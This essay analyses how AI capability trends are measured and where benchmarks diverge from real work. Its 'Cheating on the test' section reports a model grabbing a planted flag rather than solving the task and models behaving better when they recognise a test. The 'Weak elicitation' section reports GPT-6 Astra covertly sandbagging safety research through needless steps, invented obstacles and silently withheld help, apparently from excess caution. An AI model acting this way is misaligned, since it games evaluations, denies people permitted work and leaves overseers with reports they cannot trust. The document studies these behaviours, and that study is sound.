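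Even if researchers solved all these problems and tested every domain with the same slope, graders and token budget, they would still face Lewis's objection that AI capability has no scale on which every step means the same amount of improvement.

The argument is that a test score has to reflect the skill the test targets, and that skill has to reflect the broader ability people care about. Loose connections are good enough for ranking. If one pupil gets six answers right out of ten and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be silly to call that pupil 50% better. Comparing the sizes of two improvements requires both connections to be almost exact, which they are only in a few special cases. Chess is one, because being good at chess is nearly the same thing as winning games.

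Treating hours as another exception would give very strange results, even though two hours is twice as long as one. Claude Opus 4.6 had more than twice the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5, so if hours measured capability, that single update would be a bigger advance than the entire history of AI up to Opus 4.5.

Lewis suggests that time horizons may be growing exponentially because of how long people take on harder tasks, not because models' ability is growing exponentially. As a task gets harder for someone, the time they need tends to grow exponentially. Psychologists find much the same pattern in how long people take to answer test questions, and METR's contractors took many times as long as its own maintainers to make the same repairs. If this pattern holds, a model that gains ability at a steady rate will have an exponentially growing time horizon.

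Comparing domains is even harder because the time a task takes a human may not relate to its difficulty in the same way everywhere. An eight-hour drive is much like eight one-hour drives, so Tesla's time horizon doubles when the car needs help half as often. An eight-hour mathematics problem, however, usually needs ideas that a one-hour problem doesn't. The same doubling time can therefore represent different kinds of progress in the two domains.

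Lewis also describes how the acceleration of 2024 could partly be an illusion. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and progress seems to speed up around when models have mastered the short ones. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady progress would look faster from then on. In Epoch's index, benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as older ones. Lewis says this evidence is far from conclusive, but the same effect could make a domain that has just received new, sharper tests appear to improve faster than others. Cybersecurity received many new tests in 2026.

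One good reply is that many decisions don't need a scale of capability. For example, a company may only need to know when freely downloadable models will be able to take over a network like its own. The length of tasks that models can complete, the share of freelance projects that a client would accept and the price of a successful attack are worth tracking whether or not they are proportional to some deeper quantity. Lewis mostly agrees, and recommends breaking broad questions into specific ones. For cybersecurity, that could mean looking at incidents, insurance premiums and counts of newly registered flaws together. This reply justifies tracking each trend on its own, but it doesn't justify comparing them, because measures such as the price of an attack and the share of acceptable projects have no common unit.

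A more hopeful reply is that AI measurement might develop as temperature measurement did. People built useful thermometers long before they had a theory of heat. Early thermometers gave different readings because mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently as they get warmer, and scientists improved the instruments and the theory together until they had a true scale. Lewis takes this possibility seriously but sees two important differences. The thermometer readings differed by small amounts, while AI measures differ in the whole shape of the trend they show. Thermometer makers could also check their instruments against the freezing and boiling points of water, and AI has few such fixed points. Human performance can serve as a rough one, though it varies much more, even among experts, than the boiling point of water.

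Lewis also accepts that people can often rank gaps without a scale. Most people would agree that the United States is much closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is, though there is no unit of democracy. Similarly, one domain can clearly have advanced far more than another. But the difference has to be obvious without the numbers, and the gap between 4.7 months and 4.2 is far too small for that.

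### Comparisons that survive

Stretching a test's scale in any way does not change the order in which models rank, and that order can sometimes show that improvement is concentrated in certain areas. In Irregular's cyber tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on multi-stage attacks but hardly better at evading detection. Testers could make the same comparison across domains by giving one pair of models tests in hacking, laboratory planning, law and accounting. Each test would need to leave room for scores to rise and have a record of telling similar models apart, because an insensitive test shows no change even when there is one.

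Comparisons are also much more reliable when every domain is tested in the same way. The office study used the same models, rating scale and kind of prompt for 22 groups of occupations. Mertens and colleagues found that newer models had improved by broadly similar amounts in nearly all of them. The groups include computing and mathematics, and the life, physical and social sciences, as well as sales, law and personal care. This is the best evidence that progress was broad up to the autumn of 2025, at least for written answers of up to 700 words. It can't rule out faster progress in skills that require an agent to use tools for hours, such as hacking, or that some domains began to improve faster than others in 2026.

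Comparing doubling times would have obscured this result. Success falls almost three times as steeply with task length in personal care as in office support, so with an equal gain in log-odds, the doubling time would have been almost three times as long in personal care.

The dates when AI reaches human skill levels can also be compared across domains without a common unit. Computers overtook the best human players at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019. METR gives these dates as examples of how uneven AI can be. Two dates for each domain are more informative than one, because the time between them doesn't depend on where AI started in that domain. If models went from a beginner's standard to an expert's in 12 months in one field and 36 months in another, they crossed that range three times as fast in the first field, however the scores are scaled. The gap between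 beginner and expert may be wider in the second field, but people can at least examine it directly by asking how many years of training it usually takes to cross.

The lag between two groups of models can be compared across domains in the same way. For example, open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity, which would be directly comparable with the corresponding lag in mathematics or law. Epoch's estimate that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the old cyber trend is less reliable, because it depends on when a straight line would have reached the model's score, and whether the trend is straight depends on the scale used.

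## Why some domains improve faster than others

AI became much better at hacking and mathematics in 2026, but nobody knows whether its practical help in a biology laboratory improved as quickly. The usual explanation is that companies can train models much more on tasks that a program can grade. If this is right, cyberattack and parts of AI research should improve faster than laboratory work. But most skills may depend on one general ability, in which case dangerous skills would improve along with everything else. Some of the unevenness could also come from where companies spend their money, how many tokens models get in a test, or which fields have good benchmarks.

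### How training on checkable tasks works

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero without showing it how to reason. At each training step, the model tried 32 questions 16 times each. A program checked mathematics problems by comparing the final answer with the correct one, and programming problems by running the model's code on test cases.

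Each attempt then got a score relative to the other attempts at the same question:

A = (r − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

Here r is the reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one if we ignore a separate reward for using the right format. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to produce text like that of the high-scoring attempts. If only one attempt succeeds, it scores +3.87, so a rare success has an especially strong effect. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from them because their rewards don't differ.

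R1-Zero went through 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its score on the AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The method needs tasks of the right difficulty as well as a way to mark them. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at startups that build training tasks. Several wanted the model to solve a task at least 2% or 3% of the time before training on it. At a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 28% in 16 attempts and 73% in 64. Fields with plenty of tasks at every level of difficulty therefore have an advantage, because they always have some that the model can only just solve.

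### Which high-stakes skills a program can mark

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as fields where a program can check answers. A program can also check many security exercises. In a capture-the-flag task, for example, it only has to compare the model's answer with the hidden text. But AISI's results don't show whether companies train on such exercises, so the rapid progress in cyber is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

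Some automatic checks are much more reliable than others. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) reports that small models trained to pick the best of several candidate answers improved more in mathematics than in code. One likely reason is that a buggy program can pass a limited set of tests, while a good program can fail over formatting. Checks also have to be quick. DeepSeek did little training with automatic checks on software engineering because each check took too long, and Guo and colleagues found no huge improvement there over the company's previous model. Models have since improved rapidly at software, so slow checks don't necessarily hold a field back for long.

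The delays are harder to remove in a laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes an unusually fast setup in which GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein and robots at Ginkgo Bioworks tested them. The robots ran more than 36,000 reactions in six rounds, and the cost of making the protein fell by 40%. The work took six months, according to R&D World. At that pace, matching the number of attempts R1-Zero made would take about 74 years.

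That comparison is rough. OpenAI used the results to improve a recipe, not to train GPT-5, and a measured yield contains more information than a right-or-wrong grade. A company could also use many laboratories at once. But this was a favourable case because a machine could measure the product by its fluorescence, and even then people had to handle the reagents.

Written biology questions with known answers are as easy to mark as mathematics problems, so if the training explanation is right, biology test scores should rise faster than practical help. In the virology results from mid-2025, test scores were high but novices gained little in the lab. This fits the prediction, though the novices' lack of manual skill could also explain the small gain.

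### Whether the training helps with other skills

DeepSeek tested a later model, R1, before and after a stage of reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning. The last two tests in the table measure how well a model answers general requests.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 59.0% | 74.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 57.5% | 63.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 39.6% | 44.6% |
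| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.1% | 70.7% |
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 50.1% | 55.8% |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 77.0% | 73.2% |

Guo and colleagues' results don't clearly support their conclusion that the training greatly improved reasoning but had little effect on the qualities users prefer. AlpacaEval rose almost as much as LiveCodeBench, and only the gain in contest mathematics stands out. Part of that gain recovered an earlier loss, since R1-Zero had already reached 77.9%.

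A later stage added rewards from a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The AlpacaEval score then rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while the AIME score rose by less than two percentage points. So open-ended skills can improve quickly too, but this kind of reward is harder to scale. DeepSeek used it for only 400 steps because longer training might teach the model being trained to exploit flaws in the reward.

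*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) separates two factors that usually change together, the questions a model practises on and how its answers are rewarded. Mathematics and coding skills improved almost regardless of either. Practice on ordinary chat requests, with another model giving the rewards, improved them nearly as much as practice on mathematics problems marked by a program. Open-ended skills, by contrast, needed rewards from a model and improved more when the practice questions were more open-ended.

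So mathematics and code may improve fastest partly because almost any reinforcement learning helps with them, and not only because a program can check the answers, which is the usual explanation. But the experiments used models with at most eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards, and tested only single answers without extended reasoning. The results may not apply to tasks that take many steps, such as hacking a network.

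### Epoch's four measures of progress

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures and found it in three: Epoch's general index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and an index built from several mathematics benchmarks. All three had sped up compared with a single straight line through the data since 2023. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. The fourth measure, an index built from WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

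Epoch's eight candidate curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a particular date. Epoch fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff and judged it mainly by its errors over the next six months. It then added one more AI model to the data and repeated the process. For the general index, the first fit used data up to June 2024.

Epoch also removed models one at a time to see whether the best curve changed. Gradual curves still performed almost as well, so the two-to-threefold figure is only approximate. Testing on later data prevents a flexible curve from ranking first just because it fits the past. But Epoch chose with hindsight to split the data at the point when reasoning models appeared.

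*WeirdML Benchmark* describes tasks in which a model must write a machine-learning program for an unusual dataset. The model gets five attempts, with limited computing power and time, and sees its accuracy after each one. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on working under such tight limits and without outside tools.

However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real acceleration. Suppose an index rises six points a year and the early record consists of four models spread evenly over one year, each with a typical random error of two points. The estimated pace could easily be anywhere from one to 11 points a year. With eight models over two years, the range would shrink to about four to eight.

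WeirdML also doesn't fit the training explanation well. It is a programming benchmark scored by a program, so progress on it should have sped up too if checkability alone made the difference. None of the four measures focuses on work that is hard to check, so the study can't show whether AI improved more slowly at such work. Epoch warns that its results may not apply there.

WeirdML's limit of five attempts may matter more, because it gives a model very few chances to correct its work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) argues that easy checking helps both during training and while the model works. A model that can write tests for its own program can keep finding and fixing mistakes, so a bad early decision does little damage.

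By the post author's rough personal estimate in early 2026, models' 50% horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's suite. The author had expected only a fourfold gap, and also thought that models' judgement in less clear-cut situations was improving substantially more slowly than their general skill as agents.

Much of hacking allows this kind of repeated checking because an attacker can usually see whether an attack worked. But someone planning a biology experiment can't test the plan by thinking about it for longer.

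### One general ability or many

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* attributes about half the variation in benchmark scores to a single factor. Epoch used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mixture of benchmarks that captures the most variation. Every benchmark had a positive weight in this mixture, so a model that does well on one tends to do well on the others. A second factor was barely distinguishable from chance, and the rest looked like noise. Epoch filled gaps with scores from similar models, which may have made the results look slightly more uniform than they are.

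Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it compared benchmarks in pairs. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models in exactly the same order. According to Epoch's summary, the median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, but its more detailed analysis reverses the two numbers. Either way, the category makes little difference to the correlation.

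These correlations are weaker evidence for one underlying ability than they seem. Among children aged 2 to 12, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Newer AI models likewise tend to be better at everything, and Epoch notes that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to have higher correlations. Comparing models released in the same month would be more informative.

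Two skills can be strongly correlated across models and still improve at different rates. If one skill rises by one point a year and another by three, each new model scores higher than the last on both, so the rank correlation between them is 1.

Epoch describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a company that improves its models at one task improves them at all the others. Dangerous skills would then be an unavoidable by-product. In the "contingent" world, the skills are independent, but customers want all of them and companies pay for the work each one needs.

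Epoch saw a little evidence for the contingent world in "Claudiness", the Claude models' mix of strong coding and weaker mathematics. That evidence is now dated, because Claude Fable 5 has since done very well on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The weakness may have disappeared because general ability rose or because Anthropic worked on it. General abilities played a large part in AISI's plasmid tests, which fits the deep world better.

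Researchers outside Epoch tried to separate the abilities by building a version of the index that gives each model four scores instead of one. The scores cover abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. This version predicted results left out of the fit better than a single score did, so benchmarks probably measure more than one ability. Biology and chemistry questions fell under the same score as FrontierMath, which is some evidence that written science and mathematics draw on similar skills.

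But the index had scores for only about 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. Repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions, including that a new model usually improves on the previous one in its family. That assumption pushes all four ability scores up over time, so the index can't show whether the abilities really rise together.

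### Testing the explanations against each other

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on checkable tasks | Skills that a program can mark quickly improve fastest | Skills that are hard to check speed up just as much |
| One general ability | Training in one field raises skill in all of them | Extra training in one field leaves the others unchanged |
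| Commercial demand | Progress follows companies' spending | A field keeps speeding up after companies lose interest in it |
| Larger token budgets | Differences in pace shrink when budgets stay fixed | Differences remain under a fixed budget |
| Choice of benchmarks | Popular benchmarks show faster progress than randomly chosen tasks | Randomly chosen tasks improve just as quickly |

Companies have strong commercial reasons to focus on programming. Barber and Denain found that coding was still a major source of demand for training tasks, and that demand was growing quickly for tasks that use business software, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. They cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on training environments. One interviewee thought work on mathematics "might be shrinking", and a startup founder said that mathematics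 tasks were easy to make but didn't improve other skills as much.

AI solved famous open problems in mathematics unusually quickly in the second half of 2026, though progress there should have slowed if demand were the main cause. However, two people's impressions are weak evidence about spending, and companies may value mathematics for its prestige. Demand is also hard to separate from checkability, because companies prefer tasks that are both valuable and measurable. Office work is a better test because it is worth a lot of money but often has no single correct answer. If AI improves faster at office work after companies buy training tasks for it, demand will look more important. Mertens and colleagues' data end in autumn 2025, too early to show whether this happens.

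Larger token budgets can't explain all of the acceleration in cyber, because AISI kept its token cap fixed and horizons still grew faster after late 2024. Budgets may still affect comparisons between domains. AISI notes that METR's results suggest very large budgets may not help with all software tasks as they do with hacking, so raising every budget equally could make cyber appear to improve faster than other domains. The effects of budgets and training are hard to separate because, as Epoch points out, companies began using more computing power per answer, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning within the same few months.

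The choice of benchmarks could also make some domains appear to improve faster than others. METR is concerned that people build tests where they expect progress soon, and Epoch suspects that the tests on which the best models do badly attract the most attention. Those low scores leave room for a dramatic rise. The skills that are easiest to train are also often the easiest to track, because tests that a program can mark take little work to repeat for every new model. The lack of evidence that laboratory skills have accelerated may partly be due to how little they have been measured.

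The office study reduces this problem because nobody chose its tasks for how promising they looked for AI. The broad gains it found are evidence against a large bias among written tasks and against the idea that only checkable skills improve. Checkable skills may still improve faster than others, especially in long tasks where a model can keep testing its own work. Broad improvement that is faster for checkable skills seems to fit the evidence best, but nobody has measured how much faster.

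A company could measure whether hacking and other skills share an underlying ability by making two copies of one model and giving only one extra training on security exercises. If that copy also became better at biology and law, those skills would share an underlying ability with hacking. If it improved only at hacking, the company could slow progress in hacking by leaving out the training, with little effect on the rest of the model.

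Outsiders could run a cheaper experiment with WeirdML by testing old and new models twice, once with five attempts and once with tools and unlimited attempts. If progress accelerated only in the second test, the cause would probably be the models' ability to keep checking and correcting their work. Longer runs would then help models more at hacking than at any skill whose results take weeks to come back from a laboratory.

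## Where benchmark trends and real work diverge

Research on the pace of AI progress relies mostly on benchmark scores. An error that affects every model's score equally has little effect on the measured rate of improvement, but one that grows or shrinks from one generation of models to the next distorts both the scores and the rate. Even an accurate benchmark may be a poor guide to ordinary work, where people give vague instructions and no program can grade the result.

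### Leaked answers and faulty questions

Benchmark questions and their answers often reach the public web, where AI companies collect training text. A model that has seen a question can then answer it from memory. Suppose a model remembers a share m of the answers and would solve a share p of the remaining questions by itself. Then:

measured score = m + (1 − m)p

Two models might each be able to solve 50% of a benchmark without having seen the answers. If the older one finished training before the questions leaked and the newer one has memorized 20% of the answers, the newer one scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. With METR's average slope of 0.6, its time horizon would look about 60% longer, although its ability is the same. Leakage raises scores, and it also exaggerates the rate of improvement for as long as each generation has memorized more of the answers than the last. Once all models have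 memorized the same share, only the remaining questions can show improvement, so gains look slightly too small.

The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored much lower on OpenAI's replacement for ExploitBench, which could be due to a large leak or to harder questions. The FrontierMath results gave no sign that access to the problems had helped OpenAI's models.

A company can also tune a model to do well on standard tests without seeing the questions. Some Google employees doubt that Gemini 4 Argon's high scores reflect what it can do, according to *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, a Czech report by iDNES.cz on a Bloomberg story. They describe its programming as uneven, particularly when it builds websites and apps. Other employees think Google has caught up with its rivals. These are impressions from inside one company, and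 they concern the model's current ability rather than the rate of improvement. Tuning would distort the measured rate only if companies did more of it for each new model.

Faulty questions usually make scores too low, because a model that gives the right answer gets no credit when the official answer is wrong. If 10% of the questions are faulty in this way and a model's true success rate rises from 50% to 95%, its measured score rises from 45% to 85.5%. In log-odds, the true gain is 2.9 and the measured gain is 2.0, about a third less. Near the top of a benchmark, faulty questions therefore also make progress look slower than it is.

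Repairing the questions without retesting older models creates the opposite problem, because part of the jump in scores then comes from the repair. This happened when Epoch AI revised FrontierMath's hardest tier in 2026.

### Cheating on the test

A model can also get a high score by attacking the software that grades it. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, describes OpenAI's test for this, which used some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a cyber benchmark in which the model must capture a hidden piece of text. OpenAI planted a second piece of text in the surrounding test software, where a model could take it without solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol took it in most of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra never tried to.

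The post's author doubts that this shows Astra is more honest. The setup was contrived, and in half of the cases Astra's written reasoning discussed how OpenAI would grade it. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during that test. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes more generally that AI systems are typically aware when people are testing them and can choose to behave better.

Cheating always inflates benchmark scores, but its effect on the measured rate of improvement depends on whether newer models cheat more or less than older ones. Suppose an old model solves 20% of the tasks properly and cheats on another 40%, while its successor solves 60% properly and never cheats. Both score 60%, which hides a threefold improvement. If the successor cheats more than the old model, progress looks faster than it is. Evaluators can count every cheating run as a failure, but this may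 understate ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task properly.

### Weak elicitation and models that hold back

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. If poor elicitation lowers every model's score by about the same amount, it doesn't change the trend. But testers often have little time with a new model. An evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and its roughly 1,000 runs often need restarting because the testing software breaks or tasks need repair. If testers use a scaffold that suits older models, the newest point on the chart will be too low and progress will seem to slow. Fixed limits can have a similar effect, as AISI's token cap did in its cyber tests.

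A model may also not try its best. On August 20, 2026, OpenAI first noticed GPT-6 Astra doing this in AI safety research. Researchers saw it add unnecessary preliminary steps, abandon working solutions and report obstacles that didn't exist. One of them spent days making no progress with Astra on a project to evaluate sabotage by models, then progressed quickly after switching to another model. OpenAI published its investigation in November, and the blogger Zvi quotes it at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

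To test the effect, OpenAI wrote pairs of coding tasks with technically identical code, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI changed only the names of variables and functions, the comments and the documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking list in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference between the two versions.

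Open refusals explain little of this gap, as OpenAI found when it left out more and more of the runs.

| Runs left out | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 percentage points |
| Open refusals | 5 points |
| Also runs where the written reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also runs where the written reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

The last row links the drop to ethical doubts but doesn't prove that they caused it. Much safety research looks dangerous because it involves breaking into software or teaching a model to evade its monitors. OpenAI's simplest explanation is that Astra is too cautious about such work. When OpenAI added an instruction to be careful, the gap grew by half. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its ability to influence decisions about its own release, but couldn't rule out motives that never appeared in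 the written reasoning.

The gap was almost zero at the start of Astra's reinforcement learning and grew to six points by the end. In some tests, one grader used in that training gave higher scores for quietly withholding help than for refusing openly or doing the whole task. OpenAI couldn't establish that this grader was the cause.

In everyday work, too, Astra's written reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. According to OpenAI's post, as quoted by Zvi, these rates may be a lower bound, because most of the gap in the experiment came from runs whose written reasoning contained no such decision.

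This matters more than an ordinary source of error when tracking dangerous abilities, because tests of hacking or biology are full of tasks that look harmful. A fall from 16% to 10% is 0.54 in log-odds, or about 0.9 doublings at METR's average slope. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is more than three months of progress. If the same drop occurred on a cyber benchmark, a comparison of Sol with Astra would understate both Astra's level and the rate of improvement, while comparisons in harmless domains would stay accurate. Nobody has measured whether this happens on cyber benchmarks, but Astra's large gains on them suggest that any such effect did not hide most of its progress.

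### When people judge the result

Benchmarks that a program can mark leave out much of what makes work useful. A program can check that new code gives the right output, but the people who maintain it also care whether it is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole, compared with scoring by automatic tests. Agents also did worse on "messier" tasks in METR's original time-horizon study. According to a March 2026 note listed in METR's progress report, many of the code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be good enough for a project to add to its main code.

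This affects the level a great deal, especially at high success rates. The model in the earlier example had a 50% horizon of four hours, an 80% horizon of 48 minutes and a slope of 0.6. If reviewers reject one in five of the solutions that pass the automatic tests, whatever the length of the task, the model must pass the tests 62.5% of the time to produce usable work half the time. It does that on tasks of a little over two hours, so its 50% horizon falls by almost half. To produce usable work 80% of the time, it would have to pass the tests every time, so it no longer has an 80% horizon.

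The doubling time at 50% success stays the same if reviewers reject the same share of every model's passing work. If training on automatic checks teaches models to pass tests without improving the rest of their work, the rejected share will rise and the benchmark will overstate the rate of improvement. If models learn to write cleaner code, the benchmark will understate that rate. Researchers can't tell which is happening from a single study of the gap. They would need people to judge work from several generations of models by the same standard.

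Science has a similar gap between answering questions and doing research. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, models reached 93% in 2025, above the 81.2% scored by expert validators, according to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*. Yet the best systems scored below 20% on ReplicationBench, a test of reproducing results from astrophysics papers, and 38.8% on PaperArena, where people with doctorates scored 83.5%. The models tested are now old, so these results are weak evidence of what AI can do today, but they show that models can nearly saturate one test and still do poorly on related work.

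Medicine has even less evidence from real use. The same index cites a review of more than 500 clinical AI studies, in which nearly half relied on exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data.

### Trials with working programmers

In early 2025, METR tested whether AI made real software work faster and found that 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with it. Frontier models could already complete many hour-long benchmark tasks, but the developers knew their projects far better than the models did and had to check and correct their output.

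METR's earlier result is now out of date. Taken at face value, the 18% time saving for returning developers in its follow-up means that tasks done with AI went from taking 1.19 times as long as they would without it to 0.82 times as long. AI's effect on speed therefore improved by about 45% between the two trials. This is a real gain in usefulness, but it has no simple relation to the growth of time horizons, which doubled more than once over a similar period.

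METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable, for two reasons given in its progress report. The first is that developers keep tasks they expect AI to speed up out of the study, which makes the measured gain too small. More developers will do this as models improve, so the trials will also underestimate how fast the gain is growing.

The second reason is that many developers now run several agents at once. Suppose a task takes a developer two hours by hand. With AI, it takes three hours from start to finish, but the developer runs three such tasks at once. A trial that timed each task would record a 50% slowdown, even though the developer finished six hours' worth of manual work in three hours. METR is looking for other methods, such as a program that analyses records of agents' sessions and estimates how much time the agents saved.

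### Task records from inside AI companies

Companies can study real work without setting up a trial, because their staff already give agents thousands of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, was the first detailed account of this kind. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, and excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. It then grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to do them. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several groups, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

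In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) gave figures for tasks that agents completed on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents in October did better on the longer tasks than agents in March did on tasks half as long. But these success rates are much lower than METR's tests would suggest. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an average slope should complete almost 90% of three-hour tasks.

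Success also varies widely between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures for three specific tasks with its figures for three broader categories, which TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports for August to October.

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication (category) | 69% |
| Analysis (category) | 58% |
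| Building research infrastructure (category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run trained models | 25% |

Because of this spread, the overall success rate can rise even if agents don't improve. Suppose staff give agents only two kinds of task, monitoring training runs and writing code for the systems that run models. If monitoring goes from 20% of the tasks to 60%, average success rises from 36% to 57%, about as large a gain as OpenAI reported for tasks of two to four hours. OpenAI warned that part of its improvement may reflect changes in which tasks staff hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The mix was shifting toward monitoring earlier in the year, since OpenAI found a notable increase in the use of agents to monitor runs between January and August.

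The reported gain could also be too small. OpenAI's researchers have been giving agents more complex work as the models improve, and two tasks that would take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, so October's three-hour tasks may have been harder than March's. The published rates aren't enough to determine which bias was larger.

Staff value the agents despite their many failures. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, up 62% from September. To keep the best coding agents for three months, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Infobae reports that in another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Office hours attendance offers evidence that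 doesn't depend on opinion. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues with failed experiments, and attendance fell so far in 2026 that one team stopped holding them.

An agent that fails half the time can be worth this much if its failures waste little time. Suppose describing a three-hour task and checking the result takes a researcher 20 minutes, and the agent succeeds 46% of the time. Handing over 100 such tasks takes the researcher about 33 hours and replaces 138 hours of work. This depends on noticing failures quickly, which isn't always possible. OpenAI's researchers complained that agents lack judgement about research, and TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can need substantial correction.

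*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for that model, gives a less detailed account. It concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research and development from end to end. Some parts of the process are being automated, but people are still involved. This is compatible with large gains on individual tasks.

### Naam's case against the graphs

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that these company records contradict the best-known trend lines. Naam points out that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to mark them, whereas real work is messy, even in computer science. By Naam's reading of the data, agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

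To predict horizons from benchmarks, Naam uses the rule that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon. The predicted 80% horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times the companies' respective figures. Naam also finds that the original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known 2025 forecast of very rapid AI progress, overestimated the length of real tasks by more than 100 times. Exponential growth could close a gap of that size in about seven doublings, so Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict.

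Much of the gap in level may arise because the two sides measure different people's working time. METR's task lengths are based on capable newcomers, who took five to 18 times as long as regular maintainers on METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the company's systems, a 16-minute task there might take one of METR's contractors between 80 minutes and almost five hours. Naam acknowledges this difference but estimates it at up to tenfold. A tenfold difference would leave a 3.3-fold gap at OpenAI, and an 18-fold difference would leave a gap of less than twofold.

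The nine-hour figure is also a prediction from another index. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, a gap small enough that newcomers' times could explain it. But newer models are stronger, so the true gap in October was probably larger.

The difference in growth is harder to explain this way, because measuring everyone's time in the wrong units doesn't change a doubling time. The calculation below uses OpenAI's published rates for a rough check. It treats the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, and draws METR's success curve through the two resulting points for each month.

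| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 94 minutes | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Naam and METR could therefore both be right about the same agents. At 35% success, OpenAI's agents improved about as fast as METR's trend since 2023, but at 80% they barely improved. The curve flattened between March and October as its slope fell from 0.69 to 0.46, which means agents gained more on long tasks than on short ones. METR's trends at 50% and 80% success have grown at nearly the same pace, so the flattening is a real difference between OpenAI's records and the benchmark.

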